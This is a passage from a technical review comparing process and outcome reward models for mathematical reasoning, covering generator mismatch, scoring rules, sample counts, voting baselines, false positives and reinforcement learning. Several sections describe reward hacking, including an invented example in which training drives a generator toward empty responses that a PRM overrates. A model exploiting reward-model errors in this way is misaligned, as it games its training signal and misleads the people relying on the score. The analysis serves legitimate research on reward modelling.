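Monte Carlo step labels lack that advantage because they depend on the ability of the model that writes the completions. If a weak model reaches the right answer from a sound step only 10% of the time, the chance that all eight completions fail, which would label the step bad, is 0.9⁸, or 43%. With a stronger model that succeeds 60% of the time, the chance is 0.4⁸, or less than 0.1%. A PRM trained on the weak model's labels will tend to mark down steps that the stronger model could have used. Hanning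 Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason their PRMs helped a stronger generator less.

Training solutions can also bias a PRM toward longer or shorter solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compares two public PRMs, one trained on solutions by a Mistral model and the other on longer solutions by a DeepSeek model. Searches guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by the other. If only one arm of a study had such long training solutions, researchers could easily mistake the resulting length bias for an effect of supervision.

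### Who matched the generators

Uesato and colleagues normally trained an ORM on samples from the same model whose solutions it would rank. In their main comparison of reward models, the PRM's human-labelled solutions also came from that model, so generator mismatch cannot explain the near tie on GSM8K. When they used reinforcement learning to improve a generator that started from few-shot prompting, they retrained the reward model after every round. They kept the reward model fixed for generators that started from fine-tuning on worked solutions, because retraining had made no significant difference in early trials, which suggests that a modest shift in the generator may do little harm.

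OpenAI's large-scale comparison was also matched, since Lightman and colleagues used one fixed generator at each scale. But in the small-scale experiment, the labels could have introduced a mismatch. The large PRM was trained on a GPT-4 generator's solutions and then used to label those of a much weaker model, which may have made different kinds of mistakes. This could have added errors to both sets of labels that came from the large PRM, but not to the answer checks.

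*Math-Shepherd* had a much wider gap. Its training solutions came from 7B and 13B models trained for one pass on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Its reward models then ranked solutions from models of up to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned for three passes on a larger, augmented dataset. The mismatch was the same for the ORM and the PRM, so it is not strictly a confound, though it may have hurt the ORM more. When the test generator was a 7B Mistral model, nearer in size to the training generators, the PRM's lead on MATH-500 was only 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 to 4.1 for the three large generators. This would be consistent with an ORM that ranks unfamiliar solutions less accurately. However, the reward models also had a smaller backbone in the Mistral test, so the smaller lead has at least two possible causes.

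Reinforcement learning with rewards from the PRM raised the same Mistral model's majority-voting accuracy on MATH-500 from 35.1% to 42.3%. Before this training, the PRM picked right answers for 37.3% of problems and the ORM for 36.4%, both above majority voting. Afterwards, the PRM scored 41.1% and the ORM 41.3%, both below voting. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to the reward models being too weak for the improved generator. Another possibility is that the generator had learned to avoid the mistakes the PRM could detect, leaving mostly those it could not. This explanation would apply more to the PRM than to the ORM.

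### PRM800K with other generators

A version of GPT-4 generated the solutions in PRM800K, and researchers who use the dataset with other models have reported trouble. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found it "largely ineffective" for Google's PaLM 2. The resulting PRM gave some bad solutions very high scores, and even best-of-N easily exploited this by selecting them. They suspect the cause was the difference between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's, and they switched to Monte Carlo labels based on PaLM 2's own completions. *Math-Shepherd*, whose PRM beat one trained on PRM800K, gives the same explanation but adds that its own dataset was four times as large.

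Neither study changed the generator while keeping the kind and number of labels fixed. The Qwen team's results make the mismatch look less serious, at least with a newer backbone. Three of its 7B PRMs differed only in training data:

| Training solutions | Source of step labels | Best-of-8, 7B generator | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860,000 by Qwen models | Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| 860,000 by Qwen models | language model as judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
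| 264,000 from PRM800K | people | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In this comparison, PRM800K's solutions came from an unfamiliar generator and it had less than a third as many samples, yet the PRM trained on it trailed by only 1 point in ranking a Qwen model's solutions and did best at finding errors. Better labels may have made up for the mismatch. However, all three PRMs did worse than majority voting at ranking, so none of these datasets can be said to have worked well for it.

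When only the PRM trains on another generator's solutions, as in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the mismatch could hide an advantage of process supervision but couldn't produce one. The size of this effect is less clear.

### Changing the test generator

Hanning Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing both kinds of supervision across all combinations of training and test generators. They collected about 260,000 training solutions from a Mistral model and a similar number from a DeepSeek model, and trained ORMs and PRMs on each set, starting from the same 8B Llama model. They tested each set of reward models on solutions from the generator that produced its training data. They also used the reward models trained on Mistral solutions to rank solutions from a stronger generator not used in training, a DeepSeek model improved by reinforcement learning.

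| Training generator | Test generator | Test problems | PRM's lead over ORM, best-of-4 | PRM's lead over ORM, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | GSM8K | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Mistral | Mistral | MATH-500 | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | GSM8K | 0.3 points | −0.2 points |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | MATH-500 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Mistral | stronger DeepSeek | GSM8K | −0.1 points | 1.7 points |
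| Mistral | stronger DeepSeek | MATH-500 | −0.8 points | 2.2 points |

With the unseen generator, the ORM was level or ahead at four samples and clearly behind at 64. On GSM8K its accuracy at 64 samples was 88.1%, no better than a single answer from the generator. Larger samples reveal when a reward model is unreliable, as they did with OpenAI's ORM on the easiest MATH problems. Poor transfer by the ORM would therefore be expected to produce this pattern, and Hanning Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way.

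ORMs may be more fragile with unfamiliar solutions, but the evidence is too thin to establish this. The drop on MATH-500 amounts to eight problems and occurred entirely between 32 and 64 samples. The results for the unseen generator, unlike the others, lack standard deviations, and a second test with an unseen generator left out the ORM. Lee and colleagues' results are also evidence against greater fragility, because their ORM and PRM classifiers nearly tied across 14 subjects, and this held for four test generators that had written none of the training solutions.

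### Extra pretraining on critiques

Base models of the same size and family can still differ in their earlier training. Lightman and colleagues gave their base models extra pretraining on mathematical text before training any reward models. They trained the large models for two passes over about 1.5 billion tokens, of which about 500 million were critique and grading data. They trained the small models for six passes over a version without the critiques, which had about 1 billion tokens.

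The PRM and ORM at each scale had the same kind of preparation, so that alone can't have created either gap. It could still have changed the size of the gap if critiques help one kind of reward model more. Practice at criticising solutions resembles a PRM's task, so it might help the PRM learn more from each step label. It might just as well help the ORM more, because the PRM learns to locate mistakes from its labels anyway, while the ORM has no other direct source for that skill. If, for example, critiques raised a PRM from 70% to 76% and an ORM from 66% to 69%, the PRM's advantage would be 7 points with critiques and 4 without, and a laboratory that lacked such data should expect only 4.

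OpenAI's two experiments cannot show which effect was larger, because they also differed in nearly every other way. The small PRMs beat the small ORMs, so the advantage doesn't require a base model trained on critiques. But the large PRM that supplied their step labels had been trained on critiques, and some of the benefit could have reached the small models through those labels.

### Crossing supervision with backbones and generators

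A better experiment would train a PRM and an ORM for every combination of backbone and training generator, and have each reward model rank solutions from every generator. With three backbones and two generators, that takes 12 reward models, or 36 training runs with three random seeds each. Every run would use the same number of solutions. The same people or the same judge should label both generators' solutions, because if Monte Carlo labels came from each generator's own completions, the source of the labels would change along with the generator.

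For a given backbone, let $\Delta_{gh}$ be the PRM's lead when the reward models train on generator $g$'s solutions and rank generator $h$'s. The extra lead that comes from unfamiliar solutions is

$$I = \frac{\Delta_{12} + \Delta_{21}}{2} - \frac{\Delta_{11} + \Delta_{22}}{2}$$

On each side of the subtraction, each generator supplies the training solutions once and the test solutions once. If the PRM's lead is larger on one generator's solutions regardless of what the reward models were trained on, that difference cancels out.

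The results from Hanning Zhang and colleagues show why all four combinations are necessary. On MATH-500 with 64 samples, the matched leads were 0.8 and 1.6 points. The one mismatched lead was 2.2, assuming the stronger DeepSeek model can substitute for the original. Nobody has measured the other mismatched lead, with DeepSeek-trained reward models ranking the Mistral model's solutions. If it were also 2.2, $I$ would be 1.0, and unfamiliar solutions would nearly double the process advantage. If it were 0.6, $I$ would be only 0.2, and the large lead on the unseen generator would mostly reflect which solutions the reward models were ranking.

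Repeating the calculation for each backbone would show whether the process advantage itself depends on size. Adding one backbone both with and without pretraining on critiques would answer the question OpenAI's experiments leave open.

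## Ranking finished solutions: scoring rules, sample counts and baselines

Even with perfectly matched training, either a PRM or an ORM can perform better depending on how researchers use their scores. In best-of-N, an ORM gives each solution one score, while a PRM scores each step, so researchers must choose how to combine the step scores. They also choose how many solutions to rank, what baseline to report and what counts as a success.

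### From step scores to one score

The usual rules are to multiply the step scores, to take the lowest or to take the last. Suppose a PRM has scored three solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.60, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

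Solution B ranks first under the product of the step scores, A under the minimum score, and C under the last step's score. If only one of the three has the right answer, whether the PRM picks it depends entirely on the scoring rule.

Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct. If each step score is the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the step scores equals that probability. In practice, as they acknowledge, the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.98 each give a product of 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. B beats A only because it has two steps instead of four.

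The last-step rule makes more sense for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, such a PRM estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. C's scores would then mean that the solution looked doubtful after its first step but had almost certainly succeeded by its last. Multiplying them would penalise the solution for early doubt that later steps had resolved. With human labels, 0.60 means a 40% chance that step 1 is wrong, and good later steps do not change that.

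### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

OpenAI's labellers could mark a step as neutral, for instance if it was correct but made no progress. Lightman and colleagues therefore had two choices to make, and they report best-of-1,860 accuracy for all four combinations:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

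"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared several scoring rules for its PRM on the test problems and adopted the best, which produced the headline result of 78.2%. It used only one rule for its ORM, the prediction at the final token.

Reporting the best of several PRM scoring rules against a single ORM result favours the PRM, because the results are noisy. Suppose four PRM scoring rules each have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance independently shifts each measured result by about 1 point. The best of the four will average about 71%, so the PRM will seem to beat an equally good ORM by about a point. The effect is small in OpenAI's case, where the best rule is only 0.45 points above the average of the four and the worst still beats the ORM by 5 points.

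Smaller leads depend more on the scoring rule. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, their 72B ORM scored 68.9%. Their 72B PRM scored 69.3% with the product, 69.2% with the minimum and 68.5% with the last step, so it beat the ORM under the first two rules and lost under the third. They used the product in all their main comparisons, following OpenAI, so they probably did not choose it to favour the PRM. Zihan Wang and colleagues' PRM likewise beat their ORM under one rule and lost under the product and the minimum. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the rule on a separate set of questions before the test. If the ORM predicts at every token, they could also try different rules for it, such as taking its average or lowest prediction.

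### Does the best rule depend on the labels?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last step works best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum works best for those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Their detailed results, again for best-of-8 with the 7B generator, support this only in part:

| Backbone and training data | Source of step labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
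|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, *Math-Shepherd* | Monte Carlo | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama, solutions by a DeepSeek model | Monte Carlo | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen, *Math-Shepherd* | Monte Carlo | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, PRM800K | people | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen, Qwen team's data | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The last step is the worst rule for the two PRMs at the bottom, as predicted, but the best for only one of the three Monte Carlo PRMs. Even that PRM did slightly better with the product (69.5% against 69.3%) when it ranked a 72B generator's solutions. The change comes from one test set, MMLU STEM, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. The last-step rule trailed by 4.8 points on that set and led by an average of 0.6 points on the other six.

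The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a comparison between training sets. Of the two Qwen PRMs trained on public data, the one trained on human labels leads by 0.6 points when solutions are ranked by the product of their step scores, but the one trained on Monte Carlo labels leads by 0.7 points when they are ranked by the last step's score. When each PRM uses its own best rule, they differ by 0.2 points.

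### How many solutions to rank

The gap between two reward models usually depends on N. In Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, a simple model shows why. A reward model accepts or rejects each solution, and best-of-N picks at random from those it accepts. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's solutions that are right and $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every right solution, the chance of picking a right one approaches

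$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as N grows. Suppose 5% of solutions to a hard problem are right, and that a PRM accepts 1% of the wrong ones while an ORM accepts 5%. Best-of-N accuracy is then:

| N | PRM | ORM | PRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 points |
| 4 | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.0 points |
| 16 | 52.5% | 41.3% | 11.2 points |
| 64 | 82.4% | 51.2% | 31.2 points |
| No limit | 84.0% | 51.3% | 32.7 points |

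When few solutions are sampled, both models fail mostly because none of the solutions is correct. As the number of samples, N, grows, the sample almost always contains a correct solution, and accuracy depends on how many wrong ones the model also accepts. OpenAI's results fit this pattern, since the PRM's lead over the ORM grew with N. Real scores are graded rather than pass/fail, so a weak model's accuracy can fall as N grows, as happened with OpenAI's ORM on the easiest MATH problems.

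Testing both reward models at the same N keeps a comparison fair, but leads measured at different N aren't comparable between studies. A 1-point lead at N = 8 and a 6-point lead at N = 1,860 could come from equally good pairs of reward models.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong solutions caps accuracy, while rejecting right ones only slows progress towards the cap. But if the reward model accepts any wrong solutions, rejecting right ones also lowers the cap. If the PRM above also rejected half of the right solutions, its cap would fall from 84% to 72%.

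Zhang and colleagues also ran best-of-64, where the 72B ORM led the 72B PRM by 60.5% to 59.2%. This is weak evidence about the effect of N, because they also changed some of the test sets. The ORM's lead came from AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, where it got 11 of the 30 problems right and the PRM got 7. The average gave those 30 problems the same weight as the 500 in MATH-500, where the PRM led by 87.8% to 82.0%. Without AIME, the PRM would have led by about 1 point.

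### Majority voting as a baseline

A PRM can outperform an ORM because the PRM is good or because the ORM is bad, and comparing both with majority voting helps to show which. Lightman and colleagues tested their models on recent exams, with 100 solutions per question. On the 45 AP Calculus questions, the PRM scored 86.7%, the ORM 68.9% and majority voting 80.0%. The PRM therefore beat the ORM by 17.8 points, but it beat majority voting, which needs no reward model, by only 6.7 points.

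A useful ranking model should also at least beat voting, and many PRMs don't. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 results with the 7B generator, voting scored 66.2%, the PRM they trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, and the one they trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 64.9%. Since both PRMs did worse than voting, the 1-point difference between them is a weak basis for preferring either kind of label. At least one of the eight answers was right for 74.7% of problems, which is the most any ranking could achieve. Their best PRM scored 69.3%, about a third of the way from voting to that limit.

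The voting baseline is easier to beat on problems where right answers are rare. One of OpenAI's published examples is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Only about 0.1% of the generator's solutions were correct, or roughly two of 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. Voting would almost certainly have failed. Lightman and colleagues chose this example because it went well, but it shows that a reward model can pick out a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote.

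Reward-weighted voting combines the two methods. It adds the scores of solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions to the garden problem end in 18 with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and a fourth ends in 9 with a score of 0.9. Best-of-4 returns 9, but weighted voting returns 18 because the scores for 18 add up to 2.1.

This can shrink the gap between two reward models, because right solutions can outvote the wrong ones that the weaker model accepts. Suppose that in the hard problem above, 30% of all solutions give the most common wrong answer, and the ORM accepts 5% of them, the same rate as for other wrong solutions. In a large sample, accepted solutions with that answer make up 1.5% of the total, and accepted solutions with the right answer make up 5%. The right answer wins with either reward model, so the PRM's lead of almost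 33 points disappears. The benefit would be smaller if the ORM accepted common wrong answers more often than other wrong answers, which is plausible.

Lightman and colleagues found no noticeable improvement from weighted voting with their PRM, but they do not report trying it with the ORM, which had more room to improve. DeepMind used weighted voting for both of its reward models, which may have contributed to the two models' near tie on GSM8K. Agrawal and colleagues also chose answers by weighted voting in their "best-of-N" experiments, so these don't directly test their theorem about picking a single solution.

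### What a right answer can hide

Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so it can penalise a PRM for correctly rejecting flawed reasoning. Suppose that on 10 of 100 problems, no sampled solution reaches the right answer through sound reasoning. A strict PRM rejects every false positive (a right answer reached through flawed reasoning), so on those 10 problems it selects wrong answers whose mistakes it missed. A tolerant PRM accepts some of the false positives, which best-of-N counts as correct.

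| | Strict PRM | Tolerant PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 90 other problems, all with sound reasoning | 72 | 70 |
| Right answers on the 10 problems with only false positives | 0 | 6 |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 72% | 76% |
| Right answer and sound reasoning | 72% | 70% |

An ORM trained on an answer key learns to accept solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-N accuracy also counts these solutions as correct, so it can hide an advantage of process supervision that would appear if people also read the chosen solutions.

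Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels beat their PRM trained on human labels by 1 point in best-of-8 but lost to it on ProcessBench, 40.1 to 56.5. They infer that the Monte Carlo PRM's tolerance of bad reasoning inflated its best-of-8 score. However, the two PRMs also trained on different solutions, and 0.7 of the 1-point lead comes from a single test set, Minerva Math. The PRM trained on a language model's judgements is a better comparison, since it learned from the same 860,000 solutions as the Monte Carlo PRM. The reversal is smaller in this comparison, with the Monte Carlo PRM 0.6 points ahead in best-of-8 and 6.4 behind on ProcessBench.

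Tolerance is only part of the explanation. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts of ProcessBench, the Monte Carlo PRM located the mistake in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels located the mistake in 35.7% and accepted 87.3%. So the Monte Carlo PRM was often too strict, as expected if completions from sound steps tend to fail on hard problems. These false alarms lower its ProcessBench score because the benchmark uses a cut-off, whereas best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

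Other results from the same paper suggest that catching false positives and ranking well usually go together. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer with at least one wrong step. The table pools them, so each solution counts equally.

| Backbone and training data | Best-of-8, 7B generator | False positives in which the PRM located the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, *Math-Shepherd* | 64.3% | 4% |
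| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | 64.9% | 33% |
| Qwen 7B, Qwen team's data | 67.6% | 56% |
| Qwen 72B, Qwen team's data | 69.3% | 66% |

The penalty for strictness is probably real, but here it was smaller than the benefit of being a better judge overall.

ProcessBench has the opposite bias because it tests a PRM on the task it was trained for. The 72B ORM scored 38.9 on ProcessBench and the PRM scored 78.3, although they were only 0.4 points apart in best-of-8. To get step scores from the ORM, Zhang and colleagues gave it each partial solution separately, although it had been trained to score complete ones. It still beat several public PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels (step labels that are inferred rather than annotated), and concludes that step annotations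 remain particularly important for this benchmark. Studies that report only ProcessBench will tend to find a much larger advantage for process supervision than studies that report only best-of-N.

### When the last step decides the ranking

If a PRM gives its lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, the minimum rule and the last-step rule produce the same score. The PRM may then be scoring the answer, much as an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues found that in four public PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the share would be 14% for seven-step solutions. They attribute the pattern to developers tuning PRMs for best-of-N, and call it a shift from process to outcome.

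This matters for comparisons with ORMs because the step-level arm might not be using step-level information. But the evidence for the proposed cause is weak. Two of the four models are implicit PRMs, which learned only from answer labels and so had no step-level supervision to drift away from. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels also come from final answers, and the label on the last step only records whether the answer is correct. The earlier scores can still be useful despite this pattern. For one of the implicit PRMs, best-of-8 accuracy was 62.5% with the minimum step score and 58.8% with the last step's score, so the earlier scores improved the ranking.

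### How common are false positives?

The bias in best-of-N matters only if false positives are common, and published estimates differ widely. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports the share of right-answer solutions in which human annotators found a wrong step:

| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

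Zhang and colleagues saw the same rise with difficulty when people checked randomly chosen right-answer solutions from one Qwen model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also saw it in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, where annotators read solutions that reward models had selected from large samples. Larger samples raised accuracy but did not close the gap between the share of answers that were right and the share that were right with sound reasoning. The paper's ranking experiments used only an ORM, so they could not test whether a PRM would select fewer false positives.

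Wang, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) report contrary evidence in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to MATH-500 with the reference solutions, and they describe right answers with invalid reasoning as extremely rare for every model they tested. They attribute this to the large number of possible answers to a mathematics problem, which makes bad reasoning unlikely to produce the right one.

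The disagreement probably comes partly from who checked the solutions. Yu Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at detecting false positives that people had identified. Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer and had a reference solution, but a reference helps less when a solution uses a different method. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested Gemini's accuracy on 49 critiques of chatbot responses, not on mathematics. It agreed with human labels 73% of the time when judging alone and up to 94% when it could compare with a human critique. A judge that misses most false positives makes the measured rate far too low. If the true rate were 18.8%, a judge that caught one in five would give a rate below 4%.

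Definitions and models differ too. Yu Wang and colleagues count a missing derivation as an error, which raises the rate for models that skip steps, but they let annotators ignore minor slips. *ProcessBench* counts any wrong step, and its solutions come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The human estimates deserve more weight for the models they cover, especially because three studies, two of them largely by the same Qwen researchers, found the same trend with difficulty. But the rate for current models on MATH-500 is still uncertain, and the January study did not test harder problems. To settle the rate, people and Gemini would have to check the same solutions under the same definition.

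### PRMs that overrate wrong steps

Many PRMs are far better at recognizing good steps than at detecting bad ones. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH*, a test of 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, mostly by having GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K. One public PRM classified 95% of the good steps correctly but only 13% of the bad ones. People scored 83.8 overall, compared with 68.8 for the best models, general-purpose language models prompted to act as critics.

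PRMBench scores barely predicted how well seven PRMs ranked solutions. Somers' D was −0.05, on a scale from −1, when two rankings disagree on every pair, to 1, when they agree on every pair. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below the 50 expected from random guessing, yet it beat Qwen's 7B PRM in best-of-8 by 74.3% to 73.4%. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMs can rank answers well without judging the reasoning. However, the seven models' best-of-8 scores lie within 2.4 points of each other, so much of their order could be due to chance.

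The two tests also measure different things. Some PRMBench items penalise redundant steps, which do not make an answer wrong, and the mistakes GPT-4o inserted may be unlike those generators make themselves. Even the worst PRM beat voting by more than 16 points, which is odd because most PRMs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not beat voting at all. All seven PRMs may have been helped by something easier than judging the reasoning, such as recognising unfinished solutions.

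Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to training data. Most steps are correct even in wrong solutions, so a PRM that learns from one step at a time is trained on far more good steps than bad. Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench. Agrawal and colleagues retrained it on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution, using a loss that depends only on how far the better step outscores the worse one. They created extra pairs by taking a later step from the same solution as the worse step, since it would come too early. The share of wrong steps accepted fell to 47.1%, while the share of good steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Ordinary training with the extra data reduced the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%, so the new loss seems to have been essential.

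These rates describe single steps at a fixed cut-off, so they can't be used as $\alpha$ in the best-of-N formula. Leniency hurts the ranking only when it raises a wrong solution above a right one. Agrawal and colleagues still found that retraining improved answer selection on mathematics and programming problems, with the largest gains on solutions from a Llama model outside the PRM's own family. They had no ORM trained on the same solutions, so it is unclear whether fixing this bias would widen the PRM's lead or an ORM would gain as much from training with a similar loss.

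## Training the generator instead of ranking its solutions

Developers also use reward models to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator (also called the policy) writes solutions, each solution gets a reward score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model that is good at ranking solutions from a fixed generator can still be a poor training signal, because training shifts the generator towards whatever raises the score. That can include kinds of solution that the reward model overrates but that were too rare to matter before training.

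Most training methods limit this shift by penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is the one Jia and colleagues use in part of their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of solution $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. In an invented example, half of a generator's solutions are right, and a PRM scores them 0.9. One response in 1,000 is empty, and the PRM mistakenly scores it 1.0. The rest are wrong and score 0.3. The formula then gives:

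| Penalty $\beta$ | Right solutions | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% |

With the original generator, best-of-8 would return a correct solution 98.8% of the time, because a sample of eight seldom contains an empty response, which the ranker wrongly favors. Training against this ranker with a weak penalty ruins the generator. A slightly worse ranker that didn't favor empty responses would be a much better reward for training.

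### Three kinds of final-answer training

A ranking comparison needs a learned ORM because nobody has the answer key when the system is in use. Training problems usually come with a key, so final-answer training can use an exact check, a program that compares each answer with the key. The table shows how an exact check and two alternatives treat three solutions to the garden problem. The ORM scores in it are invented.

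| | Sound reasoning, right answer | Area confused with perimeter, right answer | Sound reasoning until a slip in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check as reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ORM score as reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | imitate | imitate | discard |

An exact answer check never rewards a wrong answer, however convincing, but it gives full reward to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. An ORM can reward convincing wrong answers, though it may also penalize bad reasoning that led to wrong answers in other solutions. In filtered fine-tuning, the generator writes several solutions to each problem and learns to imitate those with right answers, but gets no signal against the wrong ones. A study reporting that step-level training beats "outcome supervision" may have used any of these baselines, which are not equally strong.

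### DeepMind's policies

Uesato and colleagues trained the generator with expert iteration, which alternates between searching for good solutions and fine-tuning the generator on those it finds. They tried both kinds of reward model and an exact check, starting each time from a generator fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions.

| Training signal | Search | Solution used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
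| Exact check | 96 full solutions per problem | a random one with the right answer |
| ORM | 96 full solutions per problem | the one with the highest score |
| PRM | 96 candidates for each next step | the one built from the highest-scoring steps |

The exact-check arm is therefore a repeated form of filtered fine-tuning. Final-answer error on the test problems depended on how the researchers obtained an answer from the trained generator:

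| Training signal | Greedy decoding | Majority voting | Reward-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% with the ORM, 14.1% with the PRM |
| Exact check | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% with an ORM |
| ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% with the ORM |
| PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% with the PRM |

In greedy decoding, the generator writes one solution, choosing the most probable token each time. This uses no reward model, so the 3.2-point advantage of the ORM-trained policy, about 42 problems, comes from the policies themselves. Majority voting over 96 samples also uses no reward model, but it measures whether the right answer is the most common one. The two policies nearly tie on this measure, which is compatible with the greedy result. If 40% of a policy's samples reach the right answer and no wrong answer exceeds 20%, voting will almost certainly succeed, but the single greedy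 solution may still be wrong.

Results from reward-weighted voting depend on both the policy and the reward model. The ORM scored solutions from the ORM-trained policy and the PRM scored those from the PRM-trained policy, so comparing 12.7% with 12.9% does not isolate the effect of training. A better reward model could have compensated for a worse policy. Scoring both policies' solutions with both reward models would separate the two effects.

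The search is also a confound, although both arms generated about the same amount of text. For a four-step solution, 96 candidates at each step contain as much text as 96 full solutions. But the PRM arm selected the best of 96 four times in a row, while the ORM arm did so once. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one measure of how far selection moves a generator from its original behaviour. It is at most ln 96 − 95/96, or about 3.6, for one such choice and about 14.3 for four. The PRM arm therefore optimised much more strongly against its reward model, which gave the search more chances to exploit the model's mistakes.

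Step-by-step selection may also work less well than choosing among finished solutions. In Uesato and colleagues' early experiments with ranking at test time, choosing after every step raised final-answer error by 1 to 2 points. This might partly explain why the PRM-trained policy did worse in greedy decoding. An arm in which the PRM chose among 96 finished solutions would test this, but they did not report one.

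They also ran five rounds of training and kept the one with the lowest final-answer error on the test set, measured by weighted voting where a reward model was available. If all five rounds were equally good and chance shifted each result by about 0.5 points, the best would look about 0.6 points better than average. This advantage doesn't clearly favour either arm, since both had it, but it is three times the 0.2-point gap between them. It also exaggerates the gain over the original generator, whose stopping point they chose using separate validation problems.

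Whether step-level supervision appears to help depends on the baseline. Training with the PRM beat training with the exact check under all three decoding methods, by 0.6 to 2.6 points, but training with the ORM did about as well as training with the PRM, or better. Although the ORM learned only from answer checks, it was a better training signal than the check itself. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM had learned to recognise sound steps, while the exact check accepted any solution that reached the right number. The exact-check arm also made weak use of the check, since it ignored wrong solutions and picked at random among the right ones.

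Trace error gives some support to their explanation. When they started from a generator prompted with five worked examples instead of one fine-tuned on thousands, trace error was 12.4% after exact-check training and 5.5% after ORM training, with an ORM choosing the solutions in both cases. But the raters often disagreed. The figures were 22.8% and 8.4% if one rater's objection counted as an error. Requiring both raters to object reversed the order, with 2.1% after exact-check training and 2.6% after ORM training. When they started from the fine-tuned generator, trace error after ranking was between 3.4% and 3.8% for all three training signals.

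### PRMs against learned outcome rewards

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter generators with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small. In one arm, the reward was a PRM's score after every step, and in another it was an ORM's score at the end. A third arm used filtered fine-tuning, with eight solutions per question. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding on the full test sets.

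| Generator and test set | Before | Filtered fine-tuning | PPO with ORM | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 19.9% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

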